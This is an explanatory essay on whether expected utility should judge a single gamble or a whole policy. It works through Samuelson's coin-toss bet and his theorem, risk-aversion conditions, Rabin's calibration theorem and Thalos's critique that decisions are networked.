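# Evaluating Decisions That Will Be Repeated or Networked, and the Limits of Single-Choice Expected Utility

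## Single choices, policies and expected utility

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Its orthodox rule is to take the option with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the best-known versions of the theory, and their rivals, as apparently concerned with a "one shot only" decision. But many choices are repeated. A doctor treats the same complaint in many patients, and an insurer covers many ships. Other choices are steps in a plan and make sense only if the later steps follow. It is not obvious that the best option for a single choice is still the best in such cases.

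A gamble is an option with known possible outcomes and a probability for each, such as a lottery ticket or a bet on a coin. An instance is one occasion on which someone faces a given kind of choice, and a policy is a rule that determines what she chooses in every instance, such as "never buy the extended warranty". A bundle is several gambles accepted together. Whoever accepts a bundle must play all of it unless the terms include an option to stop. Policies and bundles overlap, but a person accepts a bundle all at once, while the instances under a policy may occur years apart and their number may be unknown.

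Utility is a number attached to an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma works through an agent's choice between a year on a boat and a year at home. Living on the boat has a utility of 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, and staying home has a utility of 100 either way. If the chance of seaworthiness is 50%, living on the boat has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, so the agent should choose the boat. This is single-choice evaluation, which scores an option without regard to the agent's other choices.

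### Two readings of utility

There are two accounts of what numbers like 200 and 20 stand for, and they lead to quite different views of risk.

On the first view, utility measures something real, either how good an outcome is for the agent or how strongly she wants it. The earliest writers on gambling used money as the measure, but it turned out to be a poor one. An extra $100 means less to someone who already has plenty. In the St. Petersburg game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize starts at $2 and doubles with every tail. The expected payout is infinite, yet most people would pay only a small sum to play. Thoma recounts that Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer both proposed taking the expectation of utility instead of money.

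On the second reading, the numbers only encode preferences. Suppose someone choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam, then on a scale where Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 0.75. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences over gambles meet four conditions: she can compare any two options; her rankings never run in a circle; no outcome is so bad that she would refuse even the tiniest chance of it in exchange for a likely improvement; and a component that two gambles share doesn't affect which of them she prefers. Such a person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, but the proof doesn't require the numbers to measure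 goodness.

The difference matters for risk aversion, which is a preference for a less spread-out gamble over one with an equal or higher expected amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between no cups and two. One cannot tolerate more than a single cup, while the other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first but is very reluctant to risk a guaranteed cup.

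If utility measures goodness, expected utility fits only the first drinker's preference. The second cup is worth nothing to her, so the toss is worth half a cup. For the other drinker, the toss and the sure thing are equally good on average, so she ought to be indifferent and her preference counts as an error. Someone who maximises expected goodness can be risk-averse about coffee or money when extra amounts do her progressively less good, but she cannot be risk-averse about goodness itself. On the representation reading, the second drinker makes no error. A utility curve that flattens as the cups add up describes both drinkers' choices, and for the second drinker the flattening reflects her attitude to risk. Stefánsson and Bradley (2017) report the complaint that this orthodox treatment conflates two kinds of attitude.

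Even on the representation reading, expected utility cannot accommodate every kind of caution. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of nothing replaced by an 89% chance of $1 million on both sides, so switching preferences violates the fourth condition above, and no utility function fits both preferences. The French economist Maurice Allais published the puzzle in 1953. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, a rival rule from 2013, allows both preferences by adding a separate function for how much weight the agent gives to improvements over the worst outcome.

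### Samuelson's bet

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty*, described a bet he had offered some colleagues over lunch. Each could call a coin toss, winning $200 if right and losing $100 if wrong. One colleague declined because he "would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but said he would gladly take a hundred such bets. Samuelson thought his willingness to take the hundred bets was a mistake.

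One play has a mean of 0.5 × $200 − 0.5 × $100 = $50. Its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is $150, since both outcomes lie $150 from the mean. Over a hundred independent plays, where no toss affects another, the means add up to $5,000. Because the plays are independent, the squares of their standard deviations also add up, to 100 × 150² = 2,250,000, so the standard deviation of the total is the square root of that, $1,500. The colleague ends up behind only if he wins 33 tosses or fewer (33 wins bring in $6,600 and 67 losses cost $6,700). The chance of that is about 0.04%, or one in 2,300.

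| Plays | Mean total | Standard deviation of total | Standard deviation of average per play | Chance of a net loss | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $150 | $150 | 50% | −$100 |
| 2 | $100 | $212 | $106 | 25% | −$200 |
| 10 | $500 | $474 | $47 | 17% | −$1,000 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $1,500 | $15 | 0.04% | −$10,000 |

In the two middle columns, the spread of the total grows with the square root of the number of plays, while the spread of the average shrinks by the same factor. By the law of large numbers, the average gain per play will almost certainly be very close to $50 after enough plays. The law does not imply that wins and losses cancel out in the total, though it is easy to misremember it that way. A net loss becomes unlikely because the mean total grows faster than its spread, even though the worst possible loss also keeps growing.

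Samuelson used the example of an insurance company that doubles the number of ships it insures. This also doubles the range of its possible losses, although people say that insuring more ships reduces the company's risk. Each owner becomes safer when more owners share the risks. On this view, the colleague should have asked for a hundred bets at a hundredth of the stakes, $2 against $1, instead of a hundred full-sized bets, which make a much larger gamble. The hundred small bets have the same $50 mean and $100 worst case as one original bet, but a standard deviation of $15 instead of $150.

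A small chance of loss does not settle whether to accept a bet, either. Samuelson's counterexample is a bet that wins a million dollars with probability 0.51 and loses a million with probability 0.49. Hardly anyone would take it, even though the bettor is more likely to win than lose. Someone who maximises expected utility must weight the utility of every outcome by its probability, including the run of a hundred losses.

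The diminishing value of money is a weak justification for the colleague's refusal of the single toss. A person whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth, a common textbook assumption, would turn the bet down only if she owned less than $200. A utility function with much stronger curvature would justify the refusal, but the economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that such curvature can have implausible consequences. Someone who maximises expected utility and would reject an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth must also reject an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. The colleague's own explanation was about how losses feel. In *Is risk aversion irrational?*, Stefánsson allows that refusing this bet seems rational if the pain of losing $100 is stronger than the joy of winning $200.

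### Scoring an act and scoring a policy

The colleague could apply expected utility in two ways. He could score each of the hundred tosses as though it were the only one, or he could treat all hundred as one option, whose outcomes are the possible totals, and score that.

A person who counts each dollar gained as 1 and each dollar lost as −2.5 is offered 100 tosses of a fair coin, each of which wins her $200 or loses her $100. If she evaluates each toss separately, its expected utility is 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 250 = −25, so she refuses them all. If she applies the same utilities to the total from all 100 tosses, the expected utility is just under 5,000, because the total is so rarely negative, and she accepts. The formula and her dislike of losses are the same in both calculations. Someone who counts every dollar equally would accept either way, since each toss has an expected utility of 50 and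 the bundle has one of 5,000.

The idea of scoring a whole policy goes back to one of the theory's founding texts, *Foundations of Statistics*, in which Leonard Savage (1972) proposed that "the choice of a policy or plan be regarded as a single decision". He summed up this approach in the proverb "Look before you leap". In his example, a cook is deciding whether to break a sixth egg, which may be rotten, into a bowl of five good ones. If the egg is bad, the cook then has to decide what to do about breakfast. Savage included that later decision in the first by listing acts that also specified what to do next, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and, in case of disaster, having toast.

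Taken to its limit, Savage's "look before you leap" principle would have each person choose now one detailed policy for the rest of her life. Savage called this utterly ridiculous, since nobody can plan even a picnic that way. In practice people isolate a small problem and apply the principle within it, but Savage admitted that he could not formulate criteria for isolating one. A later proposal, which Thoma attributes to the philosopher James Joyce, is that an agent may rely on the small problem to the extent that she has good reason to expect the full problem to give the same answer. The dispute over bets that will recur is about whether she has such a reason. Rivals of expected utility face the same difficulty. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017) found that Buchak's model, built to capture caution in small problems like Allais's, becomes risk-seeking on one natural way of including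 the agent's wider prospects in those gambles.

A policy is available only to someone who will carry it out. Ulysses would have liked to sail past the sirens unbound, but he could predict that he would stop once he heard them, so that plan was not available to him and he had himself tied to the mast. Samuelson avoided this problem in his own example by stipulating that the bettor is held to the full contract and learns the result of all hundred tosses at once.

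Expected utility can be used to evaluate a single choice or a whole policy, and separating these uses makes it easier to see what a criticism applies to. The objection that expected utility ignores the other ninety-nine tosses applies only to evaluating single choices, because an agent who evaluates the whole policy counts every toss. The philosopher Mariam Thalos, who holds that decisions are networked, makes broadly this kind of objection. Buchak objects to the formula itself, so that objection applies to a policy as much as to a single toss.

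A further question is how often, and under what conditions, evaluating a whole policy gives different advice from evaluating each choice separately. Samuelson proved that someone who would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth she could reach during a sequence of such bets must also refuse the sequence. But Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, points to examples, from Ross and others, of expected-utility maximisers who refuse one gamble and accept many. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, describes arguments that nearly every practical decision belongs to a sequence so long that risk-averse and risk-neutral theories give the same advice.

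## When a verdict on one gamble holds for many

Samuelson's colleague refused one toss but wanted a hundred. He reasoned that one toss leaves too much to luck, while over a hundred the law of averages would almost certainly put him ahead. Samuelson records that the colleague would also have refused a bundle of two tosses, and that he said he accepted expected utility as the right theory of choice. Samuelson therefore only had to prove that nobody who follows the theory could give the colleague's answers.

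His theorem is that someone who would refuse a gamble at every level of wealth she could reach during a series of independent plays must also refuse the whole series, however long it is.

### The proof

Let u(x) be the utility of having wealth x, and let E[…] stand for a probability-weighted average. Refusing the toss at wealth x means that ½u(x + 200) + ½u(x − 100) is lower than u(x). The proof works backward from the last toss.

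1. A bundle of 99 tosses leaves the bettor somewhere between $9,900 poorer and $19,800 richer than she began. Take any one of these results and call her wealth at that point x.
2. Adding a hundredth toss replaces x with an even chance of x + 200 or x − 100. She would refuse the toss at x, so the replacement lowers her expected utility.
3. The same is true for every possible x, and the odds of the last toss don't depend on the earlier ones. Averaging over all the values of x gives E[u(wealth after 100 tosses)] < E[u(wealth after 99 tosses)].
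4. The same reasoning ranks 99 tosses below 98, 98 below 97, and so on down to one toss, which ranks below none.

Each added toss makes the bundle worse, so the bundle of a hundred is the worst. Stefánsson points out that the colleague need only refuse the toss at wealth levels within the range in step 1. It seemed safe to assume that a well-paid professor would do so.

The proof doesn't require that the bettor be able to stop partway through, because steps 2 to 4 only compare one binding bundle with another. Samuelson's informal version misleadingly describes someone who is stuck with the first toss and limits her losses by refusing the last. John Aloysius (2007) worried that this turns a bundle into a sequence that the bettor can leave. Lara Buchak worried instead that someone who knows more tosses are coming may have a reason to accept the first. As Stefánsson notes, starting with the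 last toss avoids this problem, since nothing comes after it.

Samuelson's proof applies a single utility function to final wealth to find the effect of one more toss. A shorter argument would be that one toss has negative expected utility, so a hundred tosses have a hundred times as much, but this mistakenly adds utilities across tosses. *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets* (2023) explains the mistake. Suppose a person chooses n times between reward A, with utility α, and reward B, with utility ½. If utilities added up, choosing A k times would be worth αk + ½(n − k), and anyone who preferred A once would choose it every time, however large n was. The law of large numbers rules this out as a general rule, because many plays of a risky reward have a different distribution of outcomes from one play.

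The proof relies on expected utility at step 3, which assumes that if an extra toss is worse given each possible result so far, it is also worse before the results are known. Some rival theories reject this principle. In *The rationality of accepting compounds of unattractive gambles*, Chew and Epstein (1987) found that more general theories of preference permit the colleague's combination. Thalos criticises the theorem as part of her case that decisions are networked.

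The theorem also has a counterpart for acceptance. If a person would accept the toss at every level of wealth she could reach, each added toss raises her expected utility, so she should take the whole bundle.

### Constant absolute risk aversion

The verdict on a single gamble always carries over to many for people with constant absolute risk aversion, who have the same attitude to a given dollar gamble whether they are rich or poor. Their utility function is u(x) = −e^(−ax), where a measures how cautious they are, per dollar. If such a person refuses a toss at one level of wealth, she would refuse it at any other, so the theorem's condition holds automatically.

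She accepts one toss if

½e^(−200a) + ½e^(100a) < 1

With y = e^(100a), the two sides are equal when y³ − 2y² + 1 = 0, which factorises into (y − 1)(y² − y − 1) = 0. The solution y = 1 is the case of no risk aversion. The other positive solution is the golden ratio, about 1.618, so the break-even coefficient is ln(1.618)/100, or about 0.00481 per dollar.

Because the tosses are independent, the left-hand side for n tosses is the left-hand side for one toss raised to the nth power. The nth power of a positive number is below 1 exactly when the number itself is. So someone with a coefficient above 0.00481 refuses the gamble however many tosses it includes, while someone with a lower coefficient always accepts it.

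The bundle's value in money is proportional to the number of tosses. With a coefficient of 0.005, one toss is as bad as losing $1.65 for certain, and a hundred are as bad as losing $165. With a coefficient of 0.004, one toss is as good as gaining $7.47 for certain, and a hundred are as good as gaining $747.

Only two kinds of utility function reject the same gambles at all levels of wealth, according to a result by the economist Stephen Ross reported in Hammarlid (2002), *When to Accept a Sequence of Gambles that Follows a Large Deviation*. One is the exponential function above, and the other is a straight line, which represents indifference to risk. For people with any other utility function, the decision on some gambles depends on how much they own.

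### How the condition fails

Take again the person who counts each dollar gained from her present wealth as 1 and each dollar lost as −2.5. One toss scores −25, so she refuses it. Two tosses have three possible totals, and they score

¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 500 = +25

so she accepts two. She maximises expected utility throughout. The theorem doesn't apply to her because she refuses the toss only when she is within about $33 of her present wealth, where the utility function has its kink. After one toss she is $200 up or $100 down, and in either position a further toss is worth +50 to her.

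Unlike this person, the colleague refused two tosses. But if losses count more than three times as much as gains, a bundle of two also scores below zero, while a bundle of a hundred still scores close to 5,000, which fits all his answers. Samuelson had noticed that a person's utility function might have a kink, but dismissed this as a quibble because a gift of one dollar would move the person off it. That is right for the very small bets he was discussing. With a kink of this size, though, it would take a gift of more than $50 to make the colleague accept the $200 toss.

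Someone can refuse one toss and take two even if her utility function has no kink. Suppose her coefficient of absolute risk aversion is 0.0049 up to $200 above her present wealth, and zero beyond that. On a scale where one more dollar at present wealth counts as 1, a single toss changes her expected utility by about −0.8 and a pair changes it by about +5.2. She takes the pair because winning the first toss would make her rich enough to stop worrying about the second. Samuelson allowed for this in a footnote, warning that a long sequence may well be worth taking if single tosses become acceptable at higher incomes and the penalty for losses at lower incomes does not become infinite.

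The condition can also fail in the other direction, so that a person accepts one toss but refuses many. Someone with $9,000 whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth readily accepts a single toss, but she refuses a hundred if she can't stop partway. If she wins three or fewer of the hundred, she loses more than she owns. The chance of this is around 10⁻²⁵, but the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so no possible gain can make up for it.

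She would accept 89 tosses, though. Even if she lost the first 88, she would still have $200, the wealth at which a logarithmic chooser is indifferent to the toss, and at any higher wealth she wants it. The mirror image of the theorem therefore applies to all 89. She refuses a bundle of 90 because losing all 90 would leave her with nothing.

### Conditions for refusing or accepting a series

Economists have looked for properties of a utility function that show whether a verdict on one gamble holds for many, without checking every level of wealth. One group of results extends Samuelson's conclusion. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1987), in *Proper Risk Aversion*, call a person's risk aversion proper if adding one undesirable gamble can never make another, independent undesirable gamble desirable. If such a person refuses one toss at her present wealth, she will refuse any number of tosses. Two tosses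 are a pair of undesirable gambles, so she refuses the pair. The pair and a third toss are again two undesirable gambles, so she refuses all three, and so on.

Kimball's *Standard Risk Aversion* (1993) gives a condition that is easier to check. Risk aversion is proper if absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, and absolute prudence, −u‴/u″, both fall as wealth rises. Prudence governs how much someone saves as a precaution. Logarithmic utility meets the condition because the two quantities are 1/x and 2/x. The person who stops worrying $200 above her present wealth does not meet it, because her prudence jumps just where her risk aversion drops.

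Other authors asked when someone who refuses one gamble will accept a long enough series. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argued that accepting a series of good bets is consistent with expected utility and "quite usual". Lippman and Mamer (1988), in *When Many Wrongs Make a Right*, had already shown that a person will take on many individually poor investments if her utility doesn't fall too steeply for large losses. Hellwig (1995), in *The assessment of large compounds of independent gambles*, proved a stronger result. If absolute risk aversion approaches zero as wealth goes to plus or minus infinity, a person choosing between large enough bundles prefers the one with the higher mean.

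As the number of tosses grows, heavy total losses become less likely but larger. Whether the bundle becomes acceptable depends on which change is faster. Hammarlid calculated the critical rate, which for the $200 toss is again 0.00481 per dollar. A person accepts every sufficiently large bundle if some gain would improve her position and her utility for losses falls no faster than an exponential with a rate below this. The person who weights losses by 2.5 meets the second condition because her utility falls linearly.

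The person with a coefficient of 0.0049 is just on the wrong side of the threshold. She accepts a hundred tosses, and even a thousand, but she refuses two thousand because the exponential term eventually dominates.

These results assume that utility is defined for any amount of debt, since a long enough series can lose more than anybody owns. Whelan excludes such offers, arguing that negative wealth is hard to interpret and that nobody could enforce the contract. He then calculates who would accept a binding bundle that could never take all their wealth. His choosers have constant relative risk aversion, meaning that their absolute risk aversion is a constant γ divided by their wealth. They therefore become less cautious about a given sum as they get richer. The table gives the lowest wealth at which they accept each number of tosses.

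| Tosses in the bundle | Lowest wealth, γ = 1.5 | Lowest wealth, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $299 | $401 |
| 2 | $338 | $435 |
| 3 | $386 | $475 |
| 5 | $520 | $580 |
| 8 | $801 | $815 |

Someone with $420 and a γ of 2 takes one toss and refuses two. Nobody in the table refuses one toss but takes two. Kimball's condition explains why, since both of his quantities fall as wealth rises for everyone in the table.

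Whelan concludes more broadly that falling absolute risk aversion strengthens Samuelson's theorem in general. His proof is for small gambles and uses a second-order approximation of the utility function. The exponential case is a reason to distrust the proof, because his approximate formula gives a break-even coefficient for this toss of 0.0040 for one play and about 0.0004 for a hundred, while the exact coefficient is 0.00481 for both. The person who refuses one toss but takes two also counts against the general claim, because her risk aversion never rises with wealth.

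His calculations for the colleague are more persuasive. With $10,001, just enough to cover a hundred losses, a person with constant relative risk aversion would refuse the hundred tosses only if γ were above 8.5, and a single toss only if it were above 48, so no single value of γ would lead someone to refuse one toss but accept a hundred, as the colleague did. Both thresholds are far higher than empirical estimates of γ, which suggests that refusing the single toss is the odder of the colleague's two answers.

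### Options to stop

If a person would refuse the toss at every level of wealth she could reach, being allowed to stop early doesn't help her. She would refuse the last toss whatever had happened before it. Knowing that, she would treat the second-to-last toss as the last and refuse it too, and so on back to the first.

The option to stop becomes valuable when her answer depends on her wealth. Someone with $390 and a γ of 2 refuses a single toss, which she would accept only with $401, and a binding pair, which she would accept only with $435. But if she may stop after the first toss, she accepts. A win takes her to $590, and she plays again. A loss takes her to $290, and she stops. The option lowers the wealth she needs to start to about $376.

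Christian Gollier's *Repeated Optional Gambles and Risk Aversion* (1996) shows this more generally. If a person can accept or reject each of a series of identically distributed gambles as it comes, the prospect of later gambles always makes her more willing to gamble now. The result may not hold when the later gambles have different distributions.

The logarithmic chooser with $9,000 can likewise accept a hundred optional tosses, since she can stop before her wealth falls below $200. Whelan considers whether the colleague had this option to stop in mind, which would reconcile his answers with expected utility. That reading fits badly with his appeal to the law of averages, because someone who stops after a few losses doesn't play enough tosses for the averages to settle.

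### Rabin's calibration theorem

Samuelson took the colleague's refusal of one toss as given and concluded that he should refuse the hundred. Rabin concluded from the same refusal that diminishing marginal utility of wealth cannot explain it. His theorem, in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), assumes only that utility rises with wealth and that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. He applied it to the colleague's bet in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (2000). Someone who refuses that bet at every wealth level in the range Samuelson assumed must also refuse an even chance of losing $200 or gaining $20,000, which has a mean gain of $9,900.

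Let A be the utility she would lose if she lost $100. She refuses the toss, so a gain of $200 is worth at most A to her. The second half of that gain is worth no more than the first, so it is worth at most A/2. Now suppose she is already $200 richer. Losing $100 would then take away that second half, and she still refuses the toss, so the next $200 is worth at most A/2. The $200 after that is worth at most A/4, and so on. The sum A + A/2 + A/4 + … never exceeds 2A, so no gain of any size is worth more than 2A to her.

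Now suppose she is $100 poorer. She refuses the toss there too, so losing another $100 must hurt at least as much as gaining $200 would help. That $200 would restore the first $100 she lost, which is worth A, and add another $100. Losing the second $100 therefore lowers her utility by more than A, so losing $200 in total lowers it by more than 2A, which is more than any prize can make up for.

Rabin used this to challenge Samuelson's suspicion that the colleague refused because people treat very small probabilities as zero. The hundred tosses have a 1 in 2,300 chance of any loss and about a 1 in 62,000 chance of a loss of more than $1,000. Rabin calculated that for such chances to justify refusing, the colleague would have to value a dollar about 8 × 10²⁰ times as much if he were $10,000 poorer. The exponential case gives the same figure, because at the break-even coefficient the value of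 a dollar grows by a factor of 1.618 for every $100 lost, and 1.618¹⁰⁰ is about 8 × 10²⁰.

The theorem depends on the range of wealth over which the person refuses the small bet. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2005) identified this as Rabin's key assumption, and a strong one. The person who refuses the toss only within $33 of her present wealth doesn't satisfy it, and she would risk $200 for $20,000. Refusals over a limited range can still be enough, however. Rabin considers someone who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever she has less than $350,000. If her marginal utility never rises as she gets richer, then at $340,000 she must refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

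So the theorem is strong evidence against one explanation of caution about small stakes, but it doesn't show that the caution is irrational. Rabin's own explanation is loss aversion, which means that people judge results as gains or losses from their current wealth and give losses more weight. The point where gains turn into losses moves with their wealth, so they can refuse a single toss at every level of wealth and still accept a hundred pooled together. This explanation drops the assumption that utility depends only on final wealth, which both Samuelson's proof and Rabin's require.

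## The value of a choice as part of a network of choices

Samuelson thought his colleague had made a mistake, but the philosopher Mariam Thalos defends the colleague's answers as sound instrumental reasoning in *Expectational v. Instrumental Reasoning* (2017). Instrumental reasoning is reasoning about the best means to one's ends, and many philosophers take decision theory to be the formal account of it. Thalos argues that decision theory is at best an incomplete account, because it evaluates each decision as though it were independent of the agent's other decisions.

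Thalos criticizes any theory that sums up the risk in an option as a single number, which includes Buchak's theory as well as expected utility. She argues that such a theory relates an option to the agent's present goals and current alternatives, but leaves out the agent's earlier and later decisions. But how much a car tyre is worth to someone depends on how many tyres she already has and whether she owns a car. Someone tempted to go to bed without brushing her teeth should consider how skipping one night would affect the habit. Thalos calls decisions networked because their effects combine over a lifetime, often not in simple proportion.

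The tyre and the toothbrush are weak evidence for this. Expected utility is calculated from outcomes, and an outcome can include three other tyres and a car. If skipping brushing tonight makes skipping it tomorrow more likely, the calculation for tonight should include that effect. Thalos's more serious examples involve only money, and in them she argues that whether a gamble is worth playing can depend on how many times someone plays it.

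### Bundles and their parts

Thalos starts by asking what could justify Samuelson's verdict on the hundred tosses. She suggests that it needs a "simple bundling principle", by which the expected utility of a bundle is the sum of the expected utilities of its members:

EU(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) = EU(g₁) + EU(g₂) + … + EU(gₙ)

Expected money adds up from toss to toss, but Thalos denies that choices must follow the same pattern. A person can reasonably buy one lottery ticket and reasonably stop after a hundred. Someone might think it makes no sense to accept some tosses and refuse others, because every toss belongs to the same class and has the statistics of that class. A hundred tosses would then be a hundred identical problems with identical solutions.

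She is right that the principle is false in general. For the cautious person with exponential utility and a coefficient of 0.005, on a scale where present utility is −1, one toss lowers expected utility by 0.0083. A hundred tosses lower it by 1.29, while the principle implies 0.83. But this person still refuses both the single toss and the hundred, as Samuelson's theorem requires. His proof doesn't depend on the principle, because it doesn't add up the utilities of separate tosses.

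Thalos also claims, mistakenly, that the proof assumes an option to stop after any toss and so has no bearing on a colleague who commits himself to all hundred. The proof compares only binding bundles. A footnote in Thalos's own paper correctly describes the result as showing that compounding cannot make a bet fair if it is unfair in terms of utility. The theorem therefore applies to the colleague's hundred tosses, as long as he meets its condition about wealth.

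### Left and Right

Thalos's main example compares two games that cost 50 cents to play. Left pays nothing with probability 0.8, $1 with probability 0.1 and $9 with probability 0.1. Right pays $0.60 with probability 0.6 and $1.60 with probability 0.4. Both pay $1 on average:

Left: 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1

Right: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.6 = 1

These odds agree with the payouts she calculates, but not with one of her two variances (the squares of the standard deviations). For a hundred plays, she gives 82 for Left and 24 for Right. The figure for Right is correct. Left's payout has an average square of 0.1 × 1² + 0.1 × 9² = 8.2, so its variance is 8.2 − 1 = 7.2 for one play and 720 for a hundred. The difference is therefore thirtyfold rather than nearly fourfold, which helps her case.

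A gambler has $500 to spend on one of the games, enough for a thousand plays at 50 cents each. Thalos raises the price and prizes to 100 times the original amounts, so that $500 buys ten plays, and then to 1,000 times, so that it buys one. The expected final amount is $1,000 in every case, so someone who ranks the games by expected money is always indifferent between them, even though the chances of particular results are very different.

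| Plays and price | Left: $1,000 or more | Right: $1,000 or more | Left: less than $500 | Right: less than $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at $0.50 | 50% | 51% | almost 0% | 0% |
| 10 at $50 | 52% | 62% | 35% | 0% |
| 1 at $500 | 20% | 40% | 80% | 0% |

Thalos thinks the gambler can reasonably be indifferent when she has a thousand plays, but should much prefer Right when she has ten. Ten plays of Left leave her with nothing 11% of the time, while ten plays of Right return at least $600. A single play of Left at $500 is an especially poor way to make money. Thalos explains the difference by capitalization, which is how much money the gambler has available for the game relative to how much she needs for it to serve her goal. Thalos denies that the difference is only a matter of taste for risk.

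The two right-hand columns of the table fit these verdicts well. The other two fit them less well, although Thalos describes the goal as doubling one's money. With Left, the gambler is no more likely to double her $500 in a thousand plays than in ten. More plays do make her more likely to finish close to $1,000. She finishes within $100 of that amount about three-quarters of the time after a thousand plays of Left, and almost always after a thousand plays of Right. Thalos's verdicts make more sense for someone who wants her money to grow and is anxious not to lose it.

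Her account of the colleague has a similar problem. She says that 50 wins in a hundred tosses would turn his $10,000 into $20,000, but he would finish with $15,000, because he would win $10,000 and lose $5,000. He would need at least 67 wins to double his money, and the chance of that is about one in 2,300, the same as his chance of a net loss.

### Goals and utility functions

The gambler who is indifferent between Left and Right values every dollar equally, but someone whose only goal is to double her money might assign a utility of 1 to any final amount of at least $1,000 and 0 to anything less. Her expected utility is then her chance of reaching the goal, which for ten plays is 0.62 with Right and 0.52 with Left. Someone who values each extra dollar less than the last also prefers Right in all three versions, because Left has the same mean but more spread. We can therefore distinguish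 the two games by expected utility, without a theory of networks.

Thalos anticipates part of this reply. She accepts that people who pay attention to the spread of a gamble may have goals, such as security, that someone overlooked in working out their utilities. She adds that people are permitted, but not required, to consider such things. But she asks why the average should have special status at all. The answer, for anyone who meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, is that their theorem constructs utilities so that an option's average utility gives its place in that person's ranking. Thalos could reject one of the conditions, as Allais did, and she cites him with approval. But that dispute is about how to evaluate one gamble, and it would arise even if nobody ever made a second choice.

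The same reply covers Thalos's comparison of a hammer with a cheap screwdriver. The hammer might drive in a screw but might well ruin the work, while the cheap screwdriver just does the job badly. Thalos concludes that the screwdriver is a poor instrument for this purpose and the hammer isn't an instrument for it at all. She considers a lottery ticket a poor instrument for gaining wealth, like the screwdriver, unless it costs all the money the buyer has. Expected utility supports these judgments if ruining the work has a low enough utility. It also supports her view that one should use the hammer if there is no other tool and the world will end unless the screw goes in, because not trying would then be as bad as failing.

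Even the answers Samuelson's colleague gave fit a simple goal. Suppose he cares only about whether he finishes ahead, level or behind, with utilities of 0.2, 0 and −1. One toss then has an expected utility of −0.4, two have −0.1 and a hundred have almost +0.2, so he refuses one or two tosses but accepts a hundred. Samuelson's theorem doesn't apply because, once he is $200 ahead, another toss can't put him behind and he has no reason to refuse it.

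A goal this crude would lead him to treat losing $10,000 as no worse than losing $100. A related rule is worse still. Samuelson showed that if a person always picks whichever of two options is more likely to leave her better off, her preferences can run in a circle. Suppose X offers a 51% chance of gaining $1 and a 49% chance of losing $100, while Z offers a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of gaining $100. She prefers X to doing nothing, and doing nothing to Z, because in each case the option she prefers has a 51% chance of turning out better. But if X and Z are independent, Z gives the better result 74% of the time, so she also prefers Z to X. A fixed target avoids the circle because every option can be ranked by its chance of reaching the target.

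Psychologists call such a target an aspiration level. In *Between Hope and Fear*, Lopes developed a theory in which a person's choices depend partly on whether she is mainly trying to avoid bad outcomes or achieve good ones, and partly on an aspiration level set by her immediate needs and opportunities. In *When time is of the essence*, Lopes (1996) defended rules based on probabilities for people with such targets, and suggested that they may combine these rules with weighted averages.

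An experiment gives some support to the idea that repetition changes how people choose. Wedell and Böckenholt (1990), in *Moderation of Preference Reversals in the Long Run*, asked 55 students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets and to name the lowest price at which they would sell each one. In each pair, one bet offered a likely small prize and the other an unlikely large one. People often choose the bet with the likely prize but put a higher price on the other. Leaving out pairs with tied prices, this happened in 52% of cases when the students imagined playing once and 29% when they imagined playing ten times. Wedell and Böckenholt plausibly explain this by aspiration levels. A 10% chance of $100 will probably pay nothing if played once, but will almost certainly pay something if played a hundred times. The experiment doesn't settle whether people choose well, though.

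### The single case and the long run

Thalos also objects to averaging over outcomes when a person will only ever get one of them. The traditional reason for ranking gambles by their expected value is the law of large numbers. Someone who faces the same choice many times and always takes the option with the higher mean will almost certainly finish with more than if she had always taken the other. This is a good reason for an insurer with many independent policies, but it isn't obviously a reason for someone who chooses once.

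She therefore proposes a condition of faithfulness. An expected value is a good guide if the outcome is certain, or if the mix of outcomes someone gets resembles the probabilities, as a representative sample resembles a population. In ten plays of Left, a perfectly faithful sample would have eight payouts of nothing, one of $100 and one of $900, for a total of $1,000. The chance of that is 15%. A single play can't be faithful, because it has only one outcome.

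However, faithfulness has to be a matter of degree. The chance that the proportions exactly match the odds falls to about 0.2% for a thousand plays, even though they will probably be closer to the odds than they were for ten. Thalos does not say how close they must be. Samuelson also insisted, with the remark "Epsilon ain't zero," that no finite number of plays removes the risk.

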